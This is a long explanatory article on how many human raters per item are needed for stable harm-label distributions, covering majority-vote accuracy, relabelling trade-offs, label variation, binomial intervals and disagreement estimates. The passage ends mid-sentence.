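# How many raters per item are needed for stable harm label distributions

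## What a harm label distribution is and what makes it stable

A harm label distribution describes how a population would divide if everyone in it judged whether a piece of text is harmful. For example, 60% might say yes and 40% no. AI developers and researchers pay people, known as raters, to make such judgements about conversations, prompts, comments and model responses. They use the results to train models, build filters and check whether a new model behaves better than the old one. They ask only a handful of raters about each text, not the whole population, so the distribution they measure depends partly on which raters they ask.

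Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks which household medicine would make it sleep. The chatbot names one, gives no dose, and suggests talking to the neighbour first. Four of five raters call the conversation harmful, but only two of another five from the same pool do. If 60% of the pool would call it harmful, a random group of five will include exactly four who do about 26% of the time and exactly two about 23% of the time. The most common result, three of five, occurs in only 35% of groups. So the two groups may differ only because they contain different people, even if all ten raters read carefully and answered honestly.

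### The terms, worked through on one item

The conversation is an item, and one rater's answer to it is a rating. K is the number of ratings per item, each from a different rater, and N is the number of items, so a project pays for N × K ratings in all. (Letters vary: Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, writes N for the ratings per item.)

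The label distribution describes the population, and the K ratings only estimate it. *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame* (Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2022) defines a label's share as the chance of drawing a rater who would give that label. Machine learning researchers more often interpret this probability as uncertainty about what the response should be. Sampling error is the difference between the shares among the K raters and the shares in the population that arises only because so few people answered.

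Researchers summarize and use the distribution in a few common ways. The majority label is the one most raters give. The disagreement rate is the probability that two raters drawn at random give the item different labels. With two labels, it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who choose one of them. In a sample, one can count the pairs that disagree. Five raters form ten pairs, and a 4 to 1 split leaves four of them in disagreement. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the labels, measures how evenly the ratings are spread. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between two labels. A soft label is the distribution used as a training target, so a model learns "0.6 harmful, 0.4 not harmful" instead of the conventional hard label "harmful".

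| | First five raters | Second five raters | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful / not harmful | 80% / 20% | 40% / 60% | 60% / 40% |
| Majority label | harmful | not harmful | harmful |
| Disagreement rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Soft label | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The first five raters got the majority label right but understated how contested the item is. The second five got the majority label wrong but the entropy exactly right, because entropy doesn't depend on which label is more common. Which group gave the better estimate depends on whether it will be used to choose a label or to measure disagreement.

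### Stability as repeatability

A label distribution is stable at K raters per item if a new sample of K raters from the same population would produce nearly the same distribution. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) similarly describe reproducibility in machine learning as other people repeating an experiment with the same code, data and settings and getting the same result. Ratings don't fit this description neatly because repeating them normally means using different raters.

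Both "nearly" and "answer" need to be defined. In the dog conversation with K at 5, the observed share of "harmful" falls within 10 percentage points of the true 60% in only 35% of samples, because only a split of three "harmful" labels to two is close enough. The share falls within 20 points in 84% of samples, and the majority label matches the true majority in 68%. Whether five raters are enough for this item therefore depends on the chosen target and tolerance.

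A stable distribution also requires a fixed population of raters. Homan and colleagues studied 6,393 pairs of an image and a proposed label, such as a photograph and the word "muffin", and five raters answered yes, no or don't know for each pair. Raters disagreed strongly about muffins, though few chose "don't know". The researchers suggest that Americans and Canadians expect a sweet cake, while the British expect a flat savoury bread. A British rater may see no ambiguity. A distribution from British raters could repeat very well among other British raters but not in a pool that included Americans.

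It is also hard to judge from a small sample how stable its label distribution is. In the same data, all five raters agreed on yes or on no for 3,487 pairs. Homan and colleagues estimated how many pairs would be unanimous by drawing new sets of five, with replacement, from the existing ratings. This gave about 3,900, because resampling five identical ratings always produces five identical ratings. When they allowed for answers that nobody in the sample had given, in effect by adding one imaginary vote for each of the three options, the estimate fell to about 2,700. The two estimates differ by nearly 1,200 pairs, and five ratings per item are too few to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

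### Four targets

The studies of rater numbers aim at different things, which is one reason their recommendations look so far apart. Most of them have one of these four targets in view:

1. The majority label. Would fresh raters choose the same winner? A project that stores one label per item and throws the ratings away needs nothing more.
2. One item's shares. Would fresh raters put "harmful" within, say, 10 points of the same percentage? This matters wherever 55% and 95% ought to lead to different treatment.
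3. The ranking of items by disagreement. Would the same conversations come out as the most contested? A team that sends divisive cases to its policy writers needs the order more than the exact shares.
4. A comparison of two models. Would the same model win again? Sampling errors in single items partly cancel over many items, so N matters here as well as K.

A majority label can be stable even when the share of raters choosing each label is not, and it can also hide how strongly raters lean towards it. Korn and Welty illustrate this with two comments that have the same majority label, though raters lean much more clearly towards "toxic" on one than on the other. Choosing between majority labels and distributions also affects how a model is scored. According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), a model that confidently predicts the majority label on a 60–40 item may gain accuracy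 but match the human distribution less closely.

Entropy correlation is a common measure of how well a model ranks items by rater disagreement. It is the correlation across items between the entropy of the human ratings and the entropy of the model's predictions. Kohli trained models on distributions built from different numbers of raters per item and found that the models' match to the human label shares levelled off with fewer raters than their entropy correlation did. The main experiments used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli expects the same pattern in other tasks, but not the same numbers.

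Reliability, a related idea, is the share of variance in observed item scores that reflects real differences between items rather than sampling error. It rises with K, the number of raters per item. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) complain that many projects average several ratings per item but report the reliability of a single rating, which makes their data look less reliable than it is.

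To compare two models, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, keep the human ratings as a table of N items by K responses instead of reducing each item's responses to one number, as is usual. They then test whether the observed gap between the models would be less than 5% likely if the models were equally good. They found that for many common metrics, even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) explain that accuracy compares the models using the winning label, while total variation adds up the differences between the models' shares for each label and the raters' shares. The best division of a budget between N and K depends on which of these metrics the evaluator picks.

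### Where three to five ratings come from

Datasets usually have three to five ratings per item, whatever the target. Kohli gives that range for most benchmarks, and Korn and Welty give one to five as the usual number. Harm datasets are similar. The Stanford Toxicity dataset has five ratings for each of 107,620 social media comments, and the test set of MultiDomain Agreement, a collection of tweets labelled for offensiveness, has five for each of 3,057 tweets. Exceptions such as DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety, are rare.

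*Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita and colleagues, traces the number to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) and notes that the 2008 paper was about machine learning, not about evaluating it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the practice. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues wanted to know whether cheap workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could replace expert labellers.

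Snow and colleagues collected ten ratings per item. In one of their five tasks, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of groups of one to ten workers and looked for the smallest group whose average agreed with the experts at least as well as a single expert did. Over all the scales, four workers were enough, which is the study's closest figure to the later convention of three or five. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

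This result is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for rating harm. Experts supplied the standard in advance, the workers gave scores from 0 to 100, which carry more information than a yes or no, and none of the five tasks was about harm. More importantly, Snow and colleagues were asking how many non-experts it takes to match one expert. For that purpose, the spread among non-experts is noise that averaging is meant to remove. Anyone studying the spread needs to know whether it would be the same if the rating were repeated, and agreement with an expert does not measure that.

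### Disagreement as error and as variation

The convention assumes that each item has a true label and that disagreement is scatter around it. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write a rating as the item's true label (μⱼ) plus an error. They divide the error into the difficulty of the item (βⱼ), the rater's consistent habits (ρᵢ), and temporary lapses such as tiredness or distraction (σᵢⱼₜ). The rating is then Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ for rater i, item j and occasion t.

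Many questions have one correct answer, and a rater who gives a different one is mistaken. Snow and colleagues asked workers which sense of the word "president" a passage used, and the vote of ten workers matched the expert label on all but one of 177 examples. On that example, the workers voted nine to one against the expert label, which turned out to be wrong. Some harm questions probably also have one correct answer. For example, a rater who misses somebody's home address in a response has made a mistake.

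The rival view is that people can read the same text properly and still label it differently. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" has a single true label but doubts that "Is this comment toxic?" does. She calls plausible differences between raters human label variation, which excludes errors such as attention slips. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, each rater has their own true value for an item, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is that rater's persistent departure from it.

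Chew and colleagues illustrate the difference between variation and error with invented examples. In the example of variation, two raters each judge "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the answer on review. In the example of error, both raters consider "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" inoffensive, but one of them marks it offensive the first time and later rejects that answer. A single round of ratings would show the same 1 to 1 split in both cases.

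A dataset can contain both labelling errors and real differences in judgment, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) showed in *VariErr NLI*. Four raters labelled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reasons for it. They found errors in 188 of the 500 items. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so some items still had more than one label. The researchers had drawn the items from a set chosen for its ambiguity, so neither figure estimates how common errors or real differences are in harm ratings.

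Evidence closer to AI training comes from preference data, in which people choose the better of two model responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement on more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Chew and colleagues expect most labelling tasks to be mixtures of error and real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless ratings while keeping systematic disagreements. The model recovered the right answers on synthetic data, where the truth is known, but real harm ratings have no known answers to check it against.

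The two views imply different reasons for collecting more ratings. If the 60–40 split over the dog conversation is scatter around a true label, the project will eventually record "harmful", and each further rater only makes that label more certain. If the split reflects real disagreement, further raters bring the estimate closer to 60%, but the other 40% will still disagree however many raters are added.

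## Raters needed for a reliable majority label

If every item has a true label that raters sometimes miss, a short calculation shows how many raters are needed. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) presents it for data miners, who had recently become able to hire people online to label items very cheaply. The paper compares buying another rating of an already labeled item with buying a first rating of a new one. The calculation still holds for majority votes, including votes about harm. The experiments that these researchers and others ran between 2008 and 2017 are mostly of historical interest, because they used simulated raters or questions such as which objects a photograph contains. However, they show where the advice to "label more items once" comes from and why it transfers badly to harm ratings.

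### The accuracy of a majority vote

Let p be the probability that one rater gives an item its true label. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p at 0.7, that makes 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number K of raters, the accuracy q of the majority label is the sum over all the cases in which fewer than half of them are wrong:

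q = Σ C(K, i) · p^(K − i) · (1 − p)^i, for i from 0 to (K − 1)/2

Here i is the number of raters who are wrong, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to pick those i raters out of K. Sheng and colleagues drew the results as curves. The same formula gives these values:

| Accuracy of one rater (p) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 11 | K = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
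| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even in this simple theory, no single number of raters is enough in general, because the number needed depends on p, the probability that a rater is right. Getting the majority label right on 95% of items takes 3 raters at p = 0.9, 7 at 0.8, about 15 at 0.7, about 67 at 0.6 and about 270 at 0.55. At p = 0.9, three raters are nearly always enough, and adding eight more raises accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. At p = 0.55, the majority label from 21 raters is less accurate than the label from one rater who is right 70% of the time. Below p = 0.5, extra raters make the majority label worse.

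The curves flatten because two more raters can change the majority label only if it was decided by one vote and both new raters side with the minority. At p = 0.7, three raters get the label wrong by one vote on 18.9% of items. Adding two raters who are both correct fixes about half of those, or 9.3% of all items. The three raters get the label right by one vote on 44.1% of items, and adding two raters who are both wrong reverses the label on 4.0% of all items. Going from three raters to five therefore raises accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. One-vote margins become rarer as K grows, so each further pair of raters improves accuracy by less.

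If only the majority label matters, adding one rater to an odd number of raters doesn't improve accuracy. Snow and colleagues note in a footnote that four raters are no more accurate than three when ties are settled by a coin toss. The fourth rater can turn a 2–1 vote into a tie but can't overturn it, and on average the coin toss corrects exactly as many labels as it makes wrong.

### What the formula takes for granted

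The formula assumes that each item has one true label, that raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and that all items are equally difficult. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to differ in skill and make correlated errors, and they listed unequal difficulty among the topics for future study.

Correlated errors reduce the reliability of a majority label the most. If most raters misread the same slang term, an eleventh rater will probably misread it too, and a clear majority will choose the wrong label.

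Sheng and colleagues worked out a case with three raters of unequal skill. If their accuracies are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone. If the accuracies are close enough together, the majority vote is more accurate than the best rater. Projects rarely know who their best rater is, which is a good reason to use the majority vote anyway.

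Real workers vary a lot in accuracy. When Snow and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether one sentence follows from another, some were very accurate, some were careless, and a few gave answers close to noise. The majority of ten workers matched the official answer 89.7% of the time, a little below the 91% and 96% agreement that other researchers had reported among experts on parts of the same data. On a simpler task, saying which of two events in a news text came first, ten workers reached 94%. The researchers then used a small set of expert-labelled items to measure each worker's habits and weighted the votes accordingly. This raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task, averaged over groups of two to ten workers. The whole study, with 21,690 ratings over five tasks, cost $25.82, so hiring more workers was also affordable.

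A project without expert labels can estimate the weights from the ratings themselves. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, to reconcile patient histories taken by several doctors. It starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater confuses each label with each other label. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until little changes. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three raters choose label 1, yet label 1 has a probability of only 0.11, because label 2 is four times as common and the rater who chose it rarely does so by mistake. They applied the method to 20 to 25 ratings per item on the meanings of 45 English words, at a cost of $0.33 per finished label. Labels from trained students cost an estimated $0.70 each,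 and most rested on one student's judgment. The method assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats a rater who persistently holds a minority view about harm as someone who keeps confusing "harmful" with "not harmful".

### The price of a new item against the price of another rating

Better labels are only half of the choice that Sheng and colleagues studied. Most people who buy ratings want to train a model, and a model also improves with more items. Their cost model has two prices: one for obtaining an item before anyone has rated it, and one for a single rating. The total cost is

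N × (price of an item + K × price of a rating)

If ρ is the price of an item divided by the price of a rating, an item with K ratings costs as much as ρ + K ratings. Suppose ρ is 3. An item rated once then costs as much as 4 ratings and an item rated five times costs as much as 8, so the same money buys 1,000 items rated once or 500 items rated five times. If items are free, the budget for 1,000 items rated once covers only 200 items rated five times.

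Items rated for harm vary widely in cost. A comment from a public forum costs almost nothing to obtain, but a conversation in which a paid tester spends twenty minutes getting a chatbot to give a harmful answer may cost many times as much as one person's rating of it.

Sheng and colleagues tested the trade-off on 12 datasets of 958 to 8,598 examples, all with known yes-or-no answers, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. They hid the answers and simulated raters who were right with probability p. They assigned ratings round-robin, always giving the next one to the item with the fewest. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts examples by a series of simple questions, and tested it against the true answers on the 30% of examples they had set aside. They averaged each result over ten random splits of the data.

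When new items cost nothing, either relabelling existing items or labelling new ones could improve the model more. Starting from 100 mushrooms and raters with p = 0.6, further ratings of the same 100 helped more than the same number of ratings on new mushrooms. Starting from 50 mushrooms and p = 0.8, new mushrooms were better, because the labels on the original 50 soon became almost perfect and 50 examples were too few to learn from, however good their labels. Results on the other datasets were similar. Relabelling was better when the labels were poor and the model already had enough examples that a few more made little difference.

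Relabelling did better once items cost money. With ρ = 3, p = 0.6 and five ratings per item, the majority label produced a more accurate model than single ratings on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010), from the same group, repeated the comparison on eight datasets with 50 random splits. It scored models by how reliably they ranked a positive example above a negative one, rather than by accuracy. Relabelling again beat single ratings on every dataset but one, where they tied, and its lead grew as items became more expensive relative to ratings.

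These results are less general than they look. The simulated raters met the formula's assumptions by construction, so the experiments could not show what happens when those assumptions fail. The main comparisons also used very inaccurate raters. At p = 0.6, two raters agree on a yes-or-no question only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-tossing. Sheng and colleagues defended using p = 0.6 by citing five experts, no two of whom agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. But two raters who agree 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors, are each right about 77% of the time. The finding at p = 0.8 that relabelling still did relatively better as items became more expensive is probably a better guide.

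The researchers also trained models on the split of the ratings instead of the majority label, by including a weighted copy of each item for every label it had received. In the 2010 experiments, this worked better than the majority label on all eight datasets when p = 0.6 but made no difference when p = 0.8. So the split was worth keeping even for people who regarded all disagreement as error, at least when raters disagreed a lot.

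### The case for rating each item once

Snow and colleagues had already trained simple models on the 100 headlines from their emotion task. On five of seven scales, a model trained on one non-expert rating per headline did better than a model trained on one expert's ratings. They suspected that a single expert's biases affect the whole dataset, while many workers' biases partly cancel out. Using ten ratings per headline raised the average correlation with the experts' scores from 0.14 to 0.19 but cost ten times as much. The study did not test one rating each for 1,000 headlines, which would have cost the same.

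Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, made that comparison at equal cost. They treated items as free and again simulated the raters. Even with raters who were right only 55% of the time, relabelling improved the model on just 5 of 12 datasets. They attributed the difference to the kind of model, the accuracy of the raters and the size of the budget.

Their example of why the kind of model matters is a program that learns who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. If the program can only choose a cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move the cut-off, and more people near 65 help to place it. If it can divide the ages in any way, it will learn each wrong label as an exception, so cleaner labels matter more. In simulations with 500 ratings and p = 0.75, two models that draw simple boundaries did best with one rating per item, while decision trees and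 other flexible models did better with several. Sheng and colleagues had used decision trees throughout, and their main comparison included a cost for new items. Both choices favour relabelling, which explains much of the difference between the two groups' main conclusions.

Relabelling can't help if raters are perfect, and it helps little if they are nearly guessing, because the majority of a few unreliable votes is also unreliable. According to Lin and colleagues, relabelling improves label accuracy most when raters are right roughly 73% to 79% of the time. At best, voting with up to three raters adds about 10 percentage points and voting with up to seven adds almost 20.

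Larger budgets favoured single ratings over relabelling, which surprised the researchers at first. Relabelling led while ratings were scarce, but single ratings overtook it at about 4,000 ratings when p was 0.55 and at about 60,000 when p was 0.75. With enough items, the errors no longer form a pattern that the model could learn as if it were real. Lin and colleagues made an exception for test sets, where they considered accurate labels essential, and this exception matters a good deal for harm ratings.

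In *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) estimated how reliable each rater was from only one rating per item. This is normally impossible because no two raters judge the same item. Their method trains a model on the raw ratings, checks how often each rater agrees with the model's predictions, gives more weight to those who agree more, and trains again, and two rounds were enough. From a bound on the model's error, they concluded that one rating per item is the best use of a fixed budget if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time, items are free and each rater judges enough of them.

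In their experiments, one rating per item worked best even with far worse raters than that. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest picked a class at random, so the average worker was right 28% of the time. One rating per image still gave the best model. But when the researchers combined the ratings using a standard method that ignores the model's predictions, results improved as they went from one rating per image to five. The advice to collect one rating per item therefore depends on having an algorithm that can identify the good raters even when no two raters rate the same item.

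Khetan and colleagues also used real ratings from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. About nine workers per image had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a total of 35,000 ratings, using one per photograph worked better than using any larger number up to seven. This is the strongest evidence for single ratings, because real people made the mistakes. However, it comes from questions like "Is there a bicycle?", where a careful second look would settle nearly every dispute.

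A rule of thumb from Gao and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning*, shows how the price of items can decide the matter. They compare ways of buying labels by the score (2a − 1)√N, where a is the accuracy of the labels and N the number of items the budget will buy. They took the score from theoretical results on learning with wrong labels, and higher is better. Putting majority-label accuracy into it, and counting the N that single ratings would buy as 1, gives:

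| Accuracy of one rater (p) | One rating per item | Five ratings, free items | Five ratings, item costs three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

When items are free, single ratings score higher in every row. When an item costs as much as three ratings, five ratings score higher unless the raters are very good. The rule does not account for the type of model, so it would have made the wrong prediction for the 100 mushrooms, where relabelling did better even though items were free. Still, it reproduces most of a decade's apparently conflicting results with one number for the price of an item.

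### A majority without a true label

If people can read the conversation about the barking dog correctly and still disagree about it, the formula still applies, but p becomes the share of the population that holds the majority view. Then q is the probability that the majority label from K randomly drawn raters matches that view.

For the dog conversation, where 60% of the pool says "harmful", a majority vote among five raters gives the pool's minority label 32% of the time. This falls to 25% with 11 raters and 17% with 21. Reducing it to 5% would take about 67 raters for this one conversation.

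The formula's assumption of independence is easier to justify here than in its original use, where it was a strong assumption that people who share a language and a culture make independent mistakes. If a project draws raters at random from a large population, their answers to a given item are independent because of the draw, whatever the raters have in common. Most projects use whoever is available, so they can't rely on this justification.

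The assumption that all items are equally difficult fails, however, if p describes opinion about an item, because p then has to differ between a recipe for soup and a joke about a religion. Better pay or training can't raise this p unless the instructions change what raters think the question is. Putting an average p into the formula also greatly overstates the accuracy of the majority label. Suppose half the items in a dataset split 95 to 5 and the other half 55 to 45. The average p is 0.75, for which the formula gives the majority label of 11 raters an accuracy of 97%. The actual accuracy is 82%, because the label is almost always right on the lopsided items but right only 63% of the time on the contested ones. Going from 5 raters to 11 raises the actual accuracy by just 2 points. Nearly all of the extra money goes on items that were already settled or that 11 raters can't settle, which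 is one argument for giving some items more raters than others.

An evenly split item has no majority label. Whatever K is, a fresh group of raters is as likely to return one label as the other, so any majority label stored for the item is random. Under the old reading, p = 0.5 meant that the raters knew nothing, but here it may mean that the population is evenly divided, which a policy team would probably want to know.

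The change of meaning is a bigger problem for the advice to rate each item once than for the formula. Khetan and colleagues' method gives more weight to raters who agree with the model, and the model learns mostly from the majority, so a rater who reliably gives the view of the 40% would lose weight in each round. With one rating per item, no conversation would have a second rating to show that the model had got this wrong.

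### Why a flat curve leaves the shares unsettled

A project can check its majority labels by drawing smaller groups from a larger set of ratings and measuring how often the majority label changes as raters are added. If it rarely changes after the fifth rater, five raters are enough for the majority label. The share of raters who call an item harmful may still be unstable, because the majority label depends only on which side of 50% the observed share falls, and the share can change a lot without crossing 50%.

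If 80% of the population considers an item harmful, the majority label is correct in 98.8% of groups of 11 raters and 99.9% of groups of 21. Someone looking only at majority accuracy would therefore stop at 11 raters or well before. But the observed share of "harmful" ratings falls within 10 percentage points of the true 80% in only 52% of groups of 11, compared with 71% of groups of 21.

On an item that splits 90 to 10, three raters return the right majority label 97% of the time, but they can never report the right share, because the only shares possible with three raters are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The item looks unanimous in 73% of groups and looks like a two-to-one dispute in the other 27%.

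## How the error in one item's distribution shrinks with each added rater

Count each "harmful" rating as 1 and each "not harmful" rating as 0. The observed share, written p̂, is then the average of K ones and zeros. If the population's share is p, a randomly drawn rating is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent ratings add up, and dividing their sum by K divides its variance by K². Therefore

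variance of p̂ = K · p(1 − p) / K² = p(1 − p) / K

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That distance is the 95% half-width:

| Raters (K) | Half-width at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.2 or 0.8 | at p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
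| 20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

For a given number of raters, the error is largest when the pool is evenly split. It is almost as large for the conversation about the barking dog, which 60% of the pool calls harmful. Five raters measure that share to within about 43 percentage points, and getting within 10 points takes about 92 raters.

Adding one rater changes the variance from p(1 − p)/K to p(1 − p)/(K + 1), which reduces it by a fraction 1/(K + 1) for any p. The sixth rater removes 17% of the variance, the eleventh 9% and the fifty-first 2%. The standard error falls by only about half those percentages because it is the square root of the variance. For the same reason, halving the error takes four times as many raters. Going from 5 raters to 20 halves the error, and halving it again takes 80.

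The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Twenty random raters measure the opinion of a hundred million people as well as they measure that of ten thousand. However, the formula overstates the error when the pool is small. If a company cares only about the views of its own 40 contract raters and asks 20 of them, the standard error is 28% smaller than the formula gives. Asking all 40 removes the error, but the views of everyone outside the pool remain unknown.

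### Intervals for a handful of raters

The half-widths above depend on p, which the project doesn't know. The usual textbook remedy is to substitute the observed share p̂, which gives the Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K). This works badly with few raters. If all five raters agree, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that five ratings are enough to determine the population share exactly.

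Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every value of p for which the observed share would be unsurprising, using the standard error that would apply if that value were true. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2K) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/(4K²))] / (1 + z²/K)

For five raters, the two methods give:

| "Harmful" ratings out of 5 | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
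| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% |
| 3 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 4 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |

The two groups who judged the dog conversation split 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, which gives Wilson intervals of 38% to 96% and 12% to 77%. Both intervals contain the true 60%, and they overlap so much that the groups hardly contradict each other.

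A 95% interval should contain the true share in 95% of samples. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often Wald and Wilson intervals do, averaged over all possible true shares. The Wald interval contained the true share only 64% of the time with a sample of 5, 82% with 15, 88% with 30 and 92% with 100. The Wilson interval stayed between 95% and 96% at every size. The Wald interval also doesn't improve steadily as raters are added. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that for an evenly split population it contains the true share 95.1% of the time with a sample of 17 but 90.4% with 18. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a very similar Bayesian one, for samples of 40 or fewer, and nearly every harm dataset has that few raters per item.

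AI evaluation has the same problem when a test has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions and found that only Wilson and Bayesian intervals were reliable at the small sizes. Their Bayesian interval initially treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After four "harmful" ratings out of five, it runs from 36% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's. The initial assumption is doubtful for harm ratings because most items in many datasets draw few objections. A project with thousands of rated items can replace it with the distribution of shares observed in those items.

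For a quick calculation, Agresti and Coull suggest adding two imaginary ratings of each kind and then using the Wald formula. Four out of five becomes six out of nine, which gives an interval of 36% to 97%. Wilson's interval is less reliable when the true share is near 0 or 1, which matters for items that almost nobody considers harmful. With 10 raters and a true share of 1.8%, it contains the true share only 83.5% of the time.

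### Estimating how much raters disagree

The disagreement rate, D = 2p(1 − p), brings a second kind of error. The obvious estimate is the plug-in rate 2p̂(1 − p̂), which puts the observed share into the formula. It is too low on average. The mean of p̂² is p² + p(1 − p)/K, so the mean of p̂(1 − p̂) is

p − p² − p(1 − p)/K = p(1 − p) · (K − 1)/K

The plug-in estimate of an item's disagreement rate is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from its K ratings differ, when the same rating can be drawn twice. One draw in K pairs a rating with itself, which never counts as disagreement, so the estimate averages (K − 1)/K of the true rate. That is half the true rate with two raters, 80% with five and 95% with twenty. Multiplying the estimate by K/(K − 1) removes the effect of those self-pairs. For example, when five raters split 4 to 1, the plug-in rate is 0.32 and the corrected rate is 0.40,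 which matches the four disagreeing pairs out of ten.

Counting pairs works for any number of labels. In *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022) give an example in which 11 raters split 5, 3, 2 and 1 across four labels. Of the 55 pairs, 14 agree, so the corrected disagreement rate is 41/55, or 0.75. They also prove that removing ratings at random leaves the expected result unchanged, as long as each item keeps at least two. A project can therefore average corrected rates over items with different numbers of raters. With plug-in rates, an item with a true rate of 0.32 would average 0.26 with five raters and 0.30 with twenty, so items with more raters would look more contested. The proof requires the number of ratings to be unrelated to how much people disagree about the item. A project breaks that condition if it buys extra ratings only when the first few raters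 disagree.

Other sciences use the same correction. Ecologists call the quantity Simpson diversity, the chance that two animals caught at random belong to different species, and geneticists call it expected heterozygosity. *An Unbiased Estimator of Gene Diversity with Improved Variance* cautions that the corrected estimate is still too low if the sample contains relatives, who share more genes than strangers do. The estimate would likewise be too low for a project that recruited raters through their friends and colleagues, if friends tend to agree about what is harmful.

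A corrected estimate is right on average but can be inaccurate for a single item. With two labels, the true rate can't exceed 0.5, yet a 3 to 2 split gives a corrected estimate of 0.6. The estimate must sometimes be too high to balance the samples in which all raters happen to agree. For a single item that splits 80 to 20, the correction raises the root-mean-square error at K = 5 from 0.20 for the plug-in rate to 0.24, because multiplying by 5/4 also enlarges the random error. The correction helps in averages over many items, where random errors cancel but the plug-in rate's downward bias remains.

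The size of the random error follows from a general result. In 1948 Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied averages taken over all pairs (or larger groups) in a sample, which he called U-statistics. The corrected disagreement rate is one of them. Applied to two labels, the exact variance formula for U-statistics gives

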